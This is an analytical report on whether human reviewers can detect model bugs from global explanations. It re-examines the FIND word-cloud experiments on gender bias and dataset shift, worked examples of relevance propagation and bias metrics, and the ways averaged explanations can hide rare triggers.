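# How well human reviewers detect model bugs using global explanation tools

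## Global explanations, model bugs and what it means to detect one

A global explanation summarizes how a machine-learning model behaves overall, so that a person can judge whether the model has learned something it should not have. FIND is a tool that shows people only global explanations. In *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*, a survey of work on language models, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021) claimed that FIND had worked better on "significant bugs", such as gender bias in abuse detection, than on "less-obvious bugs", such as a shift between types of product review.

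Their reason was that global explanations of a complex model can hardly reveal its inner workings in a form people understand, so the reviewer misses some bugs and leaves them uncorrected. The reviewer is whoever inspects the explanation and judges the model, whether a crowd worker, domain expert or engineer. The evidence for this reason is thin, because FIND is the only one of the survey's 15 studies in which people worked from a summary of the whole model and nothing else. Ten of the others used only explanations of single outputs, and three used both single-output and global explanations. In the last, a 2018 study by Ribeiro and colleagues, participants saw rules for provoking errors but no account of the whole model.

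### Global and local explanations

A local explanation accounts for one output on one input. Its commonest form is feature attribution, a score for each part of the input that says how much that part contributed; on images, tools draw the scores as a heat map. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* puts the contrast with global explanations formally. Let f be the model and T something simpler, such as a short set of rules. T explains f on a region A of the input space if T has low complexity and approximates f well on A. For a local explanation, A is a ball: all inputs within a distance r of the one in question. For a global explanation, A is the part of the input space that matters for the task, for example the inputs on which people intend to use the model. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) thus makes even a global explanation relative to a region,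 and somebody has to choose the region. (The definition fits rule lists closely and word clouds only loosely, since a word cloud predicts nothing.)

Global explanations come in several forms. *FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) uses word clouds to explain small text classifiers, each with 30 learned features that detect certain short phrases. For each feature, the tool gathers the phrases in the training texts that activate it and prints those with stronger activations in larger type. The reviewer picks the class that the cloud fits, and the researchers compare the answer with the class that the feature supports in the model. For example, one cloud contains "love love", "love my" and "loves his". Something is wrong if these phrases count towards negative sentiment, or if they turn up in a classifier that sorts products into categories, because people love all sorts of products.

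A rule list is quicker to read. *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis* (2015) gives one for the probability of surviving the Titanic: if male and adult, 21%; else if in third class, 44%; else if in first class, 96%; else 88%. The rules apply in order, so the 44% is for women and children in third class, since the first rule already covers the men.

Feature plots suit models that add up one contribution per input feature. Such a generalised additive model has the form g(y) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + fₖ(xₖ), where g is a fixed transformation such as log-odds, and plotting each f against its x shows the model one feature at a time. In *Interpretability, Then What?*, Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022) describe how researchers found that healthcare models predicted a lower risk of dying from pneumonia for patients with asthma. The likely cause is that asthmatic patients in the training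 data got care earlier and so did better. A hospital that used these predictions to decide admissions could deny them that care. A sepsis model that Wang and colleagues examined themselves had a less dramatic oddity, a peak in predicted risk at a body temperature of about 96°F, although there is no physiological reason for 96 to be worse than 95.

For image models, concept lists name the things a network has learned to detect. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) reports "graffiti" as a concept the model uses to predict the class "freight car", and "bird feeder" as one it uses for "hummingbird". The method flags a concept when the model gives it a large weight for a class even though the two are rarely active together. Graffiti and bird feeders are spurious correlations, signals that occur with the label in the training data but are not a reason for it.

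With the Titanic list and the additive model, the reviewer reads the model itself. Word clouds and concept lists describe a network that nobody can read directly, and they show only part of it. Vasu and Mangannavar (2026), in *GLARE*, say that a faithful global explanation of a deep vision network may contain thousands of rules or prototypes, and they built an interface that lets people query the rules in plain language instead of reading them. Local explanations help with single errors but do not reveal systematic ones. Global explanations cannot replace them, though, because they often lack the detail needed to judge whether one particular prediction was fair, as Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) point out in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*

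### What counts as a bug

In machine learning, some researchers use "bug" for a mistake in the code, and others for a test error that is especially damaging or hard to explain. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) defines a model bug as contamination in training or prediction that makes a model err or learn associations that cause errors, and the survey used this definition. A model can therefore have a bug for months without producing a wrong output, until an input triggers the bad association.

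Adebayo and colleagues classify bugs by which part of training or prediction is contaminated. Training minimises a loss L((X, Y); θ), with inputs X, labels Y and parameters θ; the trained model then computes f(x) for a new input x. Training-data contamination affects X or Y. If every bird in the data appears against blue sky, the model can learn to identify birds by the sky, and wrong labels can teach it wrong associations directly. Parameter contamination affects θ, as when a coding error resets some of the weights after training. Test-time input contamination affects x, because the new inputs differ in kind from the training inputs or were preprocessed differently.

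Researchers usually study such faults by planting bugs, which means putting them into a model on purpose so that they know the right answer. Adebayo and colleagues pasted all their birds onto sky and all their dogs onto bamboo forest, trained a classifier, and tested it on backgrounds with no animal in them. It distinguished sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy, which confirmed that the model had the planted bug.

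### Detection, diagnosis and repair

"Debugging" can mean finding the cause of an error, or both finding and fixing it. Here, detection means noticing that a model is faulty, diagnosis means identifying the fault, and repair means removing it. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni counted the fix as part of debugging and left out work that reveals bugs without fixing them. Most of the existing work measures repair, since by their account it compares only a model's performance before and after debugging, or several versions of one tool.

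Reviewers can help repair a model without detecting the bug. In FIND's experiment on dataset shift, crowd workers looked at a word cloud and chose the class it was relevant to, or answered that it could be either. When the majority disagreed with the model's use of the feature, the researchers disabled it. A worker could help remove a feature that fails on new data without thinking about new data at all. People can also detect a bug without being able to repair it. Researchers had found the asthma pattern, but physicians without engineering skills had no easy way to act on such findings, which is why Wang and colleagues built their editing tool. The size of the improvement after a repair is also a poor measure of detection. If a faulty feature carries little weight, disabling it barely changes the score, even if every reviewer spotted it.

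A direct test of detection shows reviewers both faulty and sound models and asks them to judge each one. The sound models are needed to measure false alarms, where a reviewer reports a bug in a model that doesn't have it, because a reviewer who rejects every model will catch every bug. Adebayo and colleagues had people act as quality testers and rate how likely they were to recommend a model for sale, with a bug-free model among the conditions. Participants also gave a reason for their rating, which helps measure diagnosis. In a study for *DEXTER* (2025), a tool that writes reports on image classifiers, half of the task for the 100 crowd workers was to judge reports on a classifier trained with and without gender bias. A test also needs a baseline condition, in which reviewers get the same material without the explanation. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious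 Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) included one that showed only the model's predictions.

Detection by a tool is different from detection by a human reviewer. *DISCO* (2024), which extracts rules about word sequences from text classifiers, reports a 100% detection rate for shortcuts planted in one dataset. That rate describes the method's output, but human review depends on whether a person reading that output would pick out the planted rule from the legitimate ones.

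### Why group bias and distribution shift are different kinds of thing

Suppose a shop trains a sentiment classifier on reviews of clothes and shoes, and the classifier has two faults. It labels 15% of positive reviews by women as negative, compared with 5% of those by men. It also treats the phrase "my … year old" as a sign of praise, because parents write things like "my 3 year old loves this". The shop is hypothetical, but Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues found this use of the phrase in a real classifier trained on Amazon clothing reviews. If the shop later starts selling electronics and uses the same classifier, the second fault could lead it to label a review like "my 3 year old laptop no longer charges" as positive.

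The first fault is a group bias, a systematic difference in a model's errors between groups of people. The gap here is ten percentage points. Anyone who has the model, some labelled clothing reviews and the customers' gender can calculate it, though the result may differ slightly on another sample. FIND's experiments measured gender bias in a similar way, from differences in false positives and false negatives.

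Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data people later use it on. Formally, the joint distribution of inputs and labels changes between training and use, and this definition doesn't involve the model's parameters. When the shop adds electronics, the classifier's weights stay the same, and so do the word clouds, because FIND builds them from the training texts. At most, a reviewer can find a cue in the clouds that works well on clothes and might fail elsewhere. To see that cue as a bug, the reviewer has to imagine data on which it would fail. In the formal terms used earlier, the explanation holds on a region A, and the laptops lie outside it.

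Classifying bugs by source separates the two faults less cleanly. The bias comes from the training data. The laptop error also needs a spurious correlation in the training data, but it appears only when test-time inputs break that correlation. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that their categories might not neatly capture bugs with combined causes. Still, the survey compares gender bias, which shows in the model's behaviour across groups, with dataset shift, which depends on data the reviewer may never see, so obviousness is only one possible reason if reviewers do worse on shift.

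### What makes a bug conspicuous

"Obvious" also needs to be defined and broken into separate properties before anyone can test it. In this report, a bug is conspicuous if its sign is easy to see in the explanation shown, and subtle if the sign is hard to see. Conspicuousness therefore depends on the bug, the tool and the reviewer. For example, the asthma pattern stands out to a physician with a feature plot but might mean nothing to a crowd worker. At least four properties affect conspicuousness, and they can vary independently.

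Whether a global explanation reveals a bug may depend on how often the bug acts. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni suspect that global explanations may be too coarse to capture bugs that are not dominant. Gender bias can be widespread or confined to certain cases. *Argumentative Debates for Transparent Bias Detection* (2025) describes two synthetic models that are biased globally and another that switches to the unfavourable label only for women whose neighbourhood (the individuals most similar to them) already shows a bias against women. A bug's frequency is also distinct from its strength. In their 2022 paper, Adebayo and colleagues measured strength with a "spurious score". They took inputs that lacked the spurious signal and that the model put in a class other than the one tied to it, added the signal, and calculated the share that switched to the tied class. They called a model spurious if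 it scored above 0.85 and normal if it scored below 0.1. A hospital tag could score 0.9 but appear on only one X-ray in a thousand, so it would usually decide the output when present but barely affect an average over all the X-rays.

Detection also depends on which patterns the explanation can express. A word cloud can display "my 3 year old" but not the length of a review. If the shop's gender bias works through a style of writing spread over hundreds of ordinary words, the clouds will contain ordinary words. *UNMASK* (2026), a search tool for shortcuts in text classifiers, considers only patterns that a program can compute from the text, such as particular words, counts and length ratios. It therefore covers length but not anything that requires understanding, such as sarcasm. For images, the 2022 paper distinguishes visible signals, such as a text tag or a stripe pattern, from a blurred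 background, which the explanations conveyed less well. Some concept methods can test only concepts that the user has defined beforehand. Sparse autoencoders, which *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies to text classifiers, extract concepts without such a list, but someone still has to recognise what each one stands for.

A reviewer may miss a bug they do not expect, even if the tool can express it. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni report from earlier work that people tend to give feedback on the few features that differ most from what they expected. A word cloud full of "she" and "her" in an abuse detector looks wrong to a reviewer who has heard of gender bias, but "my 3 year old" in a cloud of praise looks fine. In the 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues, none of the explanation methods worked for participants who had not been warned about the spurious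 signal. A query interface like GLARE does not remove the problem, since a reviewer who asks whether the model uses snow to recognise wolves already suspects that it does.

Last, reviewers may see wrong outputs beside the explanation. Participants in the 2020 study relied mainly on the model's predictions, even when they also had heat maps. When a label is plainly wrong, a reviewer can reject the model without looking at the explanation, and without a baseline condition, researchers may credit the explanation for the detection. The shop's second fault, for example, is easy to miss in a word cloud, but a reviewer would find it in minutes by reading a page of electronics reviews with the classifier's output next to each.

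## FIND: word clouds tested on gender bias and on dataset shift

Reviewers in FIND's experiments looked at one word cloud at a time and answered a multiple-choice question about it, without ever seeing the classifier's outputs. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues used the answers to switch off parts of the classifier. They ran three experiments, all published in 2020, on whether people can read the clouds, on gender bias, and on dataset shift. The survey's claim about significant and less obvious bugs depends on the last two.

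### How FIND turns a classifier into word clouds

The classifier is a convolutional neural network, which slides small pattern detectors called filters along a text. It first trims or pads each text to 150 words and replaces each word with 300 numbers from GloVe, a ready-made table of word vectors that stays fixed during training. Each filter covers two, three or four consecutive words. At every position in the text, it multiplies the words' numbers by learned weights, adds up the results and sets negative totals to zero. The network keeps only each filter's highest value as a feature. There are ten filters of each width, so every text becomes a list f of 30 features.

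A final layer converts the features into class probabilities, p = softmax(Wf + b). The matrix W has one row per class and one column per feature, b holds one constant per class, and softmax rescales the scores to be positive and add up to 1. With two classes, this layer has 60 weights and 2 constants, while the filters have 27,030 parameters. The reviewers' answers affect only the 60 weights.

To find the words behind a feature, FIND uses layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that divides a neuron's value among its inputs. Suppose neuron k has n inputs and a constant b_k. Input j, with value x_j and weight w_jk, contributes z_jk = x_j w_jk + b_k/n. If R_k is the relevance of neuron k, input j receives

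R_{j←k} = z_jk / (ε + Σ_j′ z_j′k) × R_k,

where ε is a tiny number (here 10⁻⁷) that stabilises the division. A word's score is the sum over its 300 numbers. Researchers normally start this calculation at the output, to explain a prediction. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues start it at a feature, so the scores explain what the feature detects.

In a convolutional network, relevance flows back only to the stretch of words that gave the filter its highest value. For each training text, FIND adds that stretch to the feature's word cloud.

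### One feature by hand

In an example with invented numbers, one of the four-word filters in the hypothetical shop's sentiment classifier is applied to "my 3 year old" in a review. The words contribute 0.5, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.6, so the feature's value is 2.0. Only one layer lies between the words and the feature, so relevance propagation gives the words those same four scores. Other reviews add phrases such as "my 5 year old" to the cloud. In W, the feature's column contains 0.8 for positive and −0.4 for negative, so these phrases push the model toward a positive prediction.

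Ten crowd workers now see the cloud and choose between "positive", "negative" and "it could be either". Say that three choose positive and seven choose either. The majority disagrees with W, so the researchers disable the feature. They do this with a mask Q, a matrix of the same shape as W that initially contains only ones:

p = softmax((W ⊙ Q)f + b).

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, and setting the feature's column in Q to zero removes it from every class score.

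In a hypothetical example, the review "my 3 year old laptop no longer charges" activates the first feature and one other, a two-word filter that responds to "no longer" with a value of 1.5 and has weights of −0.3 for positive and 0.5 for negative, and b is zero. Before the repair, the positive score is 0.8 × 2.0 − 0.3 × 1.5 = 1.15 and the negative score is −0.4 × 2.0 + 0.5 × 1.5 = −0.05. Softmax turns these into a 77% probability that the review is positive. With the first feature disabled, the scores are −0.45 and 0.75, and the probability drops to 23%.

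Finally, the researchers retrain the last layer on the original training data, keeping the filters and the mask fixed. This adjusts the weights of the remaining features to compensate for the missing ones. If the original data are biased, so is the retraining data, which may affect one of the results below.

A worker who thinks a word cloud fits the opposite class and a worker who thinks it fits neither class both vote to disable the feature. The answer doesn't record why, and there is no option for a worker who agrees with the class a feature supports but distrusts the reason.

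### Whether people can read the clouds

The first experiment tested whether workers' interpretations of the word clouds matched the features' effects on the model. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues trained classifiers on deliberately small datasets so that some features would be useful and others would fit chance patterns in the training data. They used 500 examples to train classifiers that labeled Yelp restaurant reviews as positive or negative, and 100 to train classifiers that sorted Amazon product reviews into four categories.

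For Yelp, workers rated each cloud on a five-step scale from "mostly positive" to "mostly negative". The researchers scored these answers from −2 to 2 in that order if the model used the feature for the negative class, and in reverse order if it used the feature for the positive class. They averaged ten answers per cloud and sorted the features into rank A (the ten highest scores), rank B and rank C. One rank B feature with an average of 1.2 had weights of 0.137 for positive and −0.135 for negative. Some workers had linked its cloud to positive reviews, probably because of the word "delicious". A rank C feature scored −0.7 because some workers read its cloud as positive, while the model gave it a larger weight for negative (0.385) than for positive (0.209).

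The Amazon task used a different score. Workers picked one of the four categories or "none". The researchers rescaled the feature's four weights to run from 0 to 1, and the feature's score was the rescaled weight of the chosen category. For example, if the weights were 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.3, the four choices would score 1, 0.625, 0.5 and 0, and "none" would also score 0.

The researchers then disabled whole ranks and measured macro F1, a score between 0 and 1 that combines precision and recall and weights each class equally. The figures below are averages over three models trained from different random starts, and a point means 0.01.

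| Features disabled | Yelp | Amazon products |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.732 | 0.829 |
| Rank A | 0.676 | 0.744 |
| Rank B | 0.710 | 0.785 |
| Rank C | 0.743 | 0.821 |
| A and B | 0.599 | 0.556 |
| A and C | 0.678 | 0.669 |
| B and C | 0.705 | 0.754 |

Removing the features that workers rated highest hurt performance the most, while removing the lowest-rated ones hurt it little. This is decent evidence that people can interpret the word clouds, but the evidence that they can use them to improve a model is weaker. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues cite a 1.1-point rise on Yelp after they disabled rank C, but the standard deviation across the three models is about 4. Disabling rank C slightly lowered the score on the Amazon data.

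The clouds worked less well for bidirectional LSTMs, networks that read a text word by word in both directions. Their features can be negative as well as positive, so each feature needed two clouds, one for the words that raised it most and one for the words that lowered it most. Each training text supplied its top three words to each cloud. Workers judged the two clouds separately, and the researchers added the scores. On Yelp, disabling rank A lowered the model's score by 0.1 points (0.799 to 0.798), while disabling rank B lowered it by 1.4, so the features workers rated highest mattered least to the model's performance. On Amazon, the ranks fell in the expected order, but A and B differed by only half a point.

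Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suspect that three words per text do not accurately describe such a feature. They also found that many features were redundant, since disabling 20 of the 30 never lowered the score on Yelp by more than 4 points. This makes the rank A result harder to interpret, because workers may have read a feature correctly while the other features made up for its loss.

All the later results come from convolutional networks. The code that Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni released supports only those, though they planned to add LSTMs and transformers. *Explainable NLP for Human-AI Collaboration*, Lertvittayakumjorn's 2021 doctoral thesis, describes the debugging framework as one for "simple deep text classifiers". One obstacle to using it on larger models is the number of answers needed from reviewers. BERT-base, a 2018 transformer, has 768 features before its final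 layer, so ten answers per word cloud would mean 7,680 answers instead of 300.

### The gender bias experiment

The second experiment used two datasets, Biosbias and Waseem. In Biosbias, the task is to classify a short biography as a surgeon's or a nurse's. Most surgeons in such data are men and most nurses are women, so a classifier tends to rely on gender and misclassify female surgeons and male nurses. In Waseem, the task is to classify whether a text is abusive, and earlier work had found that models trained on this dataset often label harmless texts about women as abusive. The researchers also tested the Waseem models on another collection of abusive texts, Wikitoxic.

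They measured bias with two quantities, the false positive equality difference (FPED) and the false negative equality difference (FNED):

FPED = |FPR − FPR_male| + |FPR − FPR_female|

FNED = |FNR − FNR_male| + |FNR − FNR_female|

In abuse detection, the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless texts that the model labels as abusive, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of abusive texts that it labels as harmless. The subscripts restrict the calculation to texts that mention men or women, identified by a list of keywords such as "he", "husband", "she" and "girls".

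Suppose an abuse detector wrongly flags 12% of all harmless texts, 26% of the harmless texts that mention women and 8% of those that mention men. Its FPED is |0.12 − 0.26| + |0.12 − 0.08| = 0.14 + 0.04 = 0.18. If it misses 30% of all abusive texts, 20% of those that mention women and 36% of those that mention men, its FNED is 0.10 + 0.06 = 0.16. Both measures are zero when each group's error rate equals the overall rate, however high that rate is. Neither measure shows which group has the higher error rate. A text about a woman that gives only her name does not count in either group.

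Workers judged the clouds as in the worked example. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues firmly instructed them not to count gender-related terms as a sign of either class, to keep them from bringing in their own biases.

On Biosbias, the crowd's answers disabled 11.33 of the 30 features on average. FPED fell from 0.250 to 0.163 and FNED from 0.338 to 0.149, while macro F1 fell from 0.950 to 0.934. This is a clear success by the chosen measures, because the gap in false negatives (FNED) shrank by more than half and macro F1 dropped by less than two points.

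The crowd also left in some features that mixed gender with occupation. The researchers found word clouds containing phrases such as "his surgical expertise" and "she supervises nursing students", which most workers had judged relevant to the occupation. They then asked one annotator to go through all the clouds again and disable every feature whose prominent phrases contained a gender word, whatever else they contained. This removed 12 features on average, hardly more than the crowd had removed, but FPED fell to 0.118 and FNED to 0.085, both significantly lower than the crowd's results. Macro F1 was almost the same, at 0.933. The choice of features, rather than the number disabled, must therefore account for most of the difference.

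On Waseem, disabling 12 features based on the crowd's answers increased bias. FPED rose from 0.232 to 0.303, a change more than twice the standard deviation across the three models. FNED went from 0.212 to 0.220, too small a change to interpret, and macro F1 fell from 0.783 to 0.770. The crowd's choices also increased bias on Wikitoxic.

The annotator's stricter rule, which Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues call "brutal", disabled 18 of the 30 features. It reduced FPED to 0.205 and FNED to 0.184, both below the original values. However, neither figure was significantly better than both alternatives in the researchers' test, and macro F1 fell by 4 points to 0.743. Most of that loss came from the abusive class, whose F1 fell from 0.682 to 0.614. On Wikitoxic, the rule reduced FNED but barely changed FPED, which was only 0.052 to begin with, and macro F1 fell by 1 point. The models were also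 poor at finding abuse in that collection, with an F1 of 0.179 for the abusive class.

### Why the crowd's choices failed on abusive language

The Waseem clouds contained phrases like "these girls are terrible", which are both abusive and about women. A worker choosing between "abusive", "non-abusive" and "it could be either" will reasonably answer "abusive", even when told to disregard gender terms, because "terrible" still points to abuse without "girls". That answer matches W, so the feature stays.

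The feature's bias depends on how much of its value comes from "girls". In an invented example, the phrase "these girls are terrible" has a value of 2.0, with "girls" contributing 1.1, "terrible" 0.7, and "these" and "are" 0.1 each. If "lovely" contributes nothing, the harmless phrase "these girls are lovely" still has a value of 1.3. If "girls" contributed 0.1 and "terrible" 1.7, the harmless phrase would have a value of only 0.3. The cloud would print "these girls are terrible" in the same size in both cases, because the type size depends on the value of the whole phrase. Relevance propagation calculates a score for each word, but FIND's clouds for convolutional networks don't show those scores.

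The mixed phrases explain why the bias survived but do not by themselves explain the increase, which Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues call unexpected. Retraining is a plausible cause. After losing 12 features, the last layer had to fit the same biased data with the other 18, and it may have given more weight to those that responded to both women and abuse. This is a guess, because the paper gives no bias scores for the model between masking and retraining.

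Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues do discuss a related limitation, which is that one feature can detect several patterns. If a filter responds to insults and to harmless phrases about women, its cloud will contain both, and the mask can only keep or remove the whole feature. They suggest combining FIND with training methods that keep different patterns in separate features. That would help with two phrases in one cloud, but not necessarily with "these girls are terrible", where the useful word and the harmful one are in the same phrase.

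### The dataset shift experiment

In the third experiment, the researchers trained classifiers on one source of text and tested them on others. Workers used the same interface as before.

One task was distinguishing posts about Christianity from posts about atheism in 20 Newsgroups, a collection of old internet discussions. The researchers trained classifiers on 863 posts and tested them on Religion, a set of 1,819 web pages on the same two subjects. The word clouds for atheism contained many personal names, such as Keith, Gregg and Schneider. Frequent posters' names predict the class well within the newsgroup but are useless on the web pages. Based on the workers' answers, the researchers disabled 14.33 features on average, leaving features for words such as "atheists" and "science". Macro F1 on the web pages rose from 0.731 to 0.799, and F1 for the atheism class rose by about 15 points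 from 0.567. On the newsgroup posts, macro F1 fell from 0.853 to 0.828, as expected, because the classifiers had lost clues that worked there.

In the other task, the researchers trained sentiment classifiers on 3,000 Amazon reviews of clothes, shoes and jewellery. They tested them on reviews of digital music, on a mixture of product types, and on Yelp's restaurant reviews. The workers' answers disabled only 6 features. One of these was the feature for "my … year old", from which the shop example comes. The gains were small:

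- On music reviews, macro F1 rose from 0.695 to 0.701.
- On mixed products, it rose from 0.793 to 0.797.
- On Yelp, it started at 0.789, and the average over all three test sets increased.

Macro F1 on clothing reviews, the domain the classifiers were trained on, fell from 0.862 to 0.856, a loss as large as the gain on music. The gains on music and mixed products were statistically significant, but with test sets of 8,302 and 100,000 reviews, even small differences can be. The size of the gains also depends on the formula for macro F1. Averaging the F1 scores of the two classes gives a gain on music of 1.4 points instead of 0.6, all from the negative class.

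The crowd's choices recovered a much larger share of the loss from dataset shift in the newsgroup task than in the clothing task. Before the repair, the newsgroup classifiers scored 12.2 points lower on the web pages than on newsgroup posts, and the crowd's choices recovered 6.8 of those points, or 56%. The clothing classifiers scored 16.7 points lower on music than on clothes, and the crowd's choices recovered 0.6 of those points, or about 4%. These percentages are only a rough guide, since part of each loss may come from new vocabulary, which disabling features can't fix.

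### The survey's claim against the results

According to Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, FIND worked better on gender bias in abusive language detection than on dataset shift between product types. The crowd's results for the four tasks look like this:

| Bug and task | Features disabled | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender bias, surgeon or nurse | 11.33 | FPED | 0.250 | 0.163 |
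| | | FNED | 0.338 | 0.149 |
| Gender bias, abusive language | 12 | FPED | 0.232 | 0.303 |
| | | FNED | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| Shift, newsgroups to web pages | 14.33 | Macro F1 | 0.731 | 0.799 |
| Shift, clothes to music | 6 | Macro F1 | 0.695 | 0.701 |
| Shift, clothes to mixed products | 6 | Macro F1 | 0.793 | 0.797 |

(Lower is better for FPED and FNED, and higher is better for macro F1.)

On the survey's two examples, the crowd's results are the opposite of what the survey claims. The crowd slightly improved the model on the bug that the survey says FIND handles less well, and made it worse on the bug that the survey says FIND handles well, which was the only case where the model got worse.

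Read more generously, the survey may have meant the annotator's result on Waseem, where both bias measures ended below their original values. But the reduction was small and statistically uncertain, and macro F1 fell by 4 points. The task also required very little judgement about the model. The rule was to disable every feature whose prominent phrases contained a gender word, and a short program could apply something close to it with the keyword list that the researchers used to calculate FPED. The researchers introduced the rule only after inspecting the clouds themselves, so they, if anyone, detected the mixed phrases.

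The survey's claim may instead be about gender bias in general, with abusive language as a badly chosen example. The surgeon and nurse result is much more impressive than the clothing result. But on that reading, the newsgroup result is an equally good reason to say that FIND works on dataset shift. Each type of bug has one task that went well and one that did not, so the claim holds only if one compares the good result for bias with the poor result for shift. The conference slides by Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues give results for the two good cases and refer to the paper for the others, so a listener would have had no reason to think that FIND was worse at shift.

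The survey attributed the weaker result to bugs that people cannot see in global explanations. The original paper gives a different explanation for the clothing reviews: most of the features were relevant to sentiment anyway and led to correct predictions in most cases. That would mean the gain was small because there was little to fix. The only artefact that the paper describes for this task is "my … year old", and the crowd's answers disabled it. Workers may have overlooked other faulty features, but nobody can say how many, because the researchers had not planted any bugs and had no list of faulty features to compare with the answers.

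### What else differed between the experiments

Even if the results had matched the claim, they could not show that obviousness was the reason, because Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues told workers on the bias tasks which kind of word to distrust. The paper describes no such hint about personal names or customers' family phrases for the shift tasks. The hint should have given FIND an advantage on gender bias, which makes the Waseem result more striking. It also weakens the claim at the end of the paper that FIND can deal with several biases at once even when people are unaware of them, because workers in the bias experiment were told about the bias in advance.

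The outcome measures have no common scale, so a fall of 0.087 in FPED can't be compared directly with a rise of 0.068 in macro F1. FPED here compares error rates between groups on familiar data, and macro F1 measures overall performance on unfamiliar data.

The number of cases is also small, with two tasks for each type of bug and three models for each task that differed only in their random initialization. Comparing the three models shows how much results vary when the same network is retrained on the same data, but provides almost no evidence about how FIND would do on a third source of gender bias or another kind of shift. Two tasks with opposite outcomes are too few to estimate a typical result.

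The researchers also compared each debugged model only with the original, not with a model that had lost the same number of features chosen at random or for their small weights. Cutting a third of the features and retraining might change a model's bias or its performance on new data even if the features were chosen without looking at the word clouds. The comparison between the crowd and the annotator on Biosbias suggests that the choice of features matters, but the annotator was one person rather than a group and had different instructions.

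Most importantly for detection, the researchers never asked the workers whether the model had a bug. The workers judged word clouds only from models that the researchers already believed to be faulty, so no false-alarm rate can be calculated. A majority vote also doesn't show how many people noticed anything, since six votes out of ten disable a feature just as ten do. On Waseem, every worker may have noticed the word "girls" and still answered "abusive", because that was the correct answer to the question.

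### What remains of the claim

The visibility of the artefact in the word clouds explains the results better than the type of bug does. Workers could reject a name like Keith as a sign of atheism without knowing anything about the web pages, so a shift bug could be easy to repair even though the clouds do not show the shift itself. In the biographies, the crowd reduced the gender bias but kept the features that mixed gender with occupation. The bias fell further when the annotator removed them. In the abusive texts, the gender words were part of abusive phrases, and the crowd's choices backfired.

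The clothing reviews fit this pattern less well. "My … year old" does not look like an error to everyone, but enough workers rejected it, and the gain may be small because few features were faulty. The role of visibility is a reasonable hypothesis for better experiments to test, since there were only four tasks and the pattern emerges only once the results are known. The hypothesis also needs a qualification, because workers could see "girls" in the Waseem clouds but not how much the model relied on it.

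The survey's more cautious passages fit the evidence better. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni repeat other researchers' criticism that debugging experiments often use obvious artefacts, which simple preprocessing such as deleting punctuation and names could remove. This applies to FIND's best result on dataset shift, where names were a large part of the problem. Five of the survey's 15 studies used 20 Newsgroups. In one, from 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues improved a classifier over three rounds by showing crowd workers local explanations, so success on this dataset does not require global explanations.

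Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni have doubts about global explanations for rarer bugs, but they do not recommend simply replacing them with local explanations, because a reviewer might have to read many of those to see a rare bug a few times. They suggest studying explanations for groups of predictions, such as all the false positives of one class. None of the 15 studies had tried this. On Waseem, it would mean showing reviewers the harmless texts that the model had labelled as abusive, which could include words such as "girls".

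## What a summary of a whole model leaves out

Reviewers could not tell from FIND's word clouds how much each word in a phrase counted. A global explanation can omit a bug in three ways. The method may average over so many inputs that a rare trigger barely affects the result. It may describe the model with harmless-looking features that happen to give the same outputs. Or it may use only data on which the bug causes no errors.

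### Rare triggers and averages

Suppose a sentiment classifier has learned to treat a product code as praise. The code occurs in 1 of 100 reviews, where it has a weight of 0.9, while an ordinary feature has a weight of 0.3 in all 100. The code's mean importance is 0.9/100 = 0.009, so its bar in a chart of mean importance would be about 33 times shorter than the ordinary feature's, even though the code matters three times as much in the one review that contains it. Reading single explanations at random doesn't help much, because someone who reads six of the 100 has only a 6% chance of seeing the code.

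Recent methods still average over inputs, so they can leave out a feature that affects few of them. In *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, Koriche and Bounia (2026) explain a classifier f by a set K of at most k features, keeping k small because people can handle only about four or five interacting variables. The relevance of K is the probability that f(x) = f(z), where x is a random input and z is another random input that agrees with x on every feature in K. Suppose f gives a positive label whenever an input contains a certain word or a product code. The word appears in half of all inputs and the code, independently, in 1%. If K contains only the word, two inputs with the word always get the same label, and two without it do so with probability 0.99² + 0.01² = 0.9802. The relevance is therefore (1 + 0.9802)/2 ≈ 0.99, although K omits the code. Adding the code would raise the relevance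 by less than one percentage point, so a feature that changed more labels would usually take its place.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) presents SP-LIME, a method for choosing which local explanations to show. The explanations come from LIME, which explains a classifier's output on a text by deleting random words and recording the classifier's output on each shortened version. LIME then fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to versions close to the original. The linear model is limited to a few words, and each word's coefficient is its weight in the explanation.

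SP-LIME runs LIME on every text and puts the absolute weights in a matrix W, with a row for each text and a column for each word. The importance of word j is

I_j = √(Σ_i W_ij).

The product code scores √0.9 ≈ 0.95 and the ordinary feature √30 ≈ 5.5. The square root keeps the order of the features but narrows the gap from a factor of 33 to about 6. This matters because the next step adds the scores up. For a set V of texts, the coverage is

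c(V, W, I) = Σ_j 1[W_ij > 0 for some text i in V] × I_j.

The bracketed term is 1 if word j appears in the explanation of at least one chosen text and 0 otherwise, so each word counts once however often the reviewer sees it. The reviewer has time for B texts. Finding the B texts with the highest coverage is computationally hard, so SP-LIME uses a greedy method that starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the text that raises coverage most. This guarantees at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

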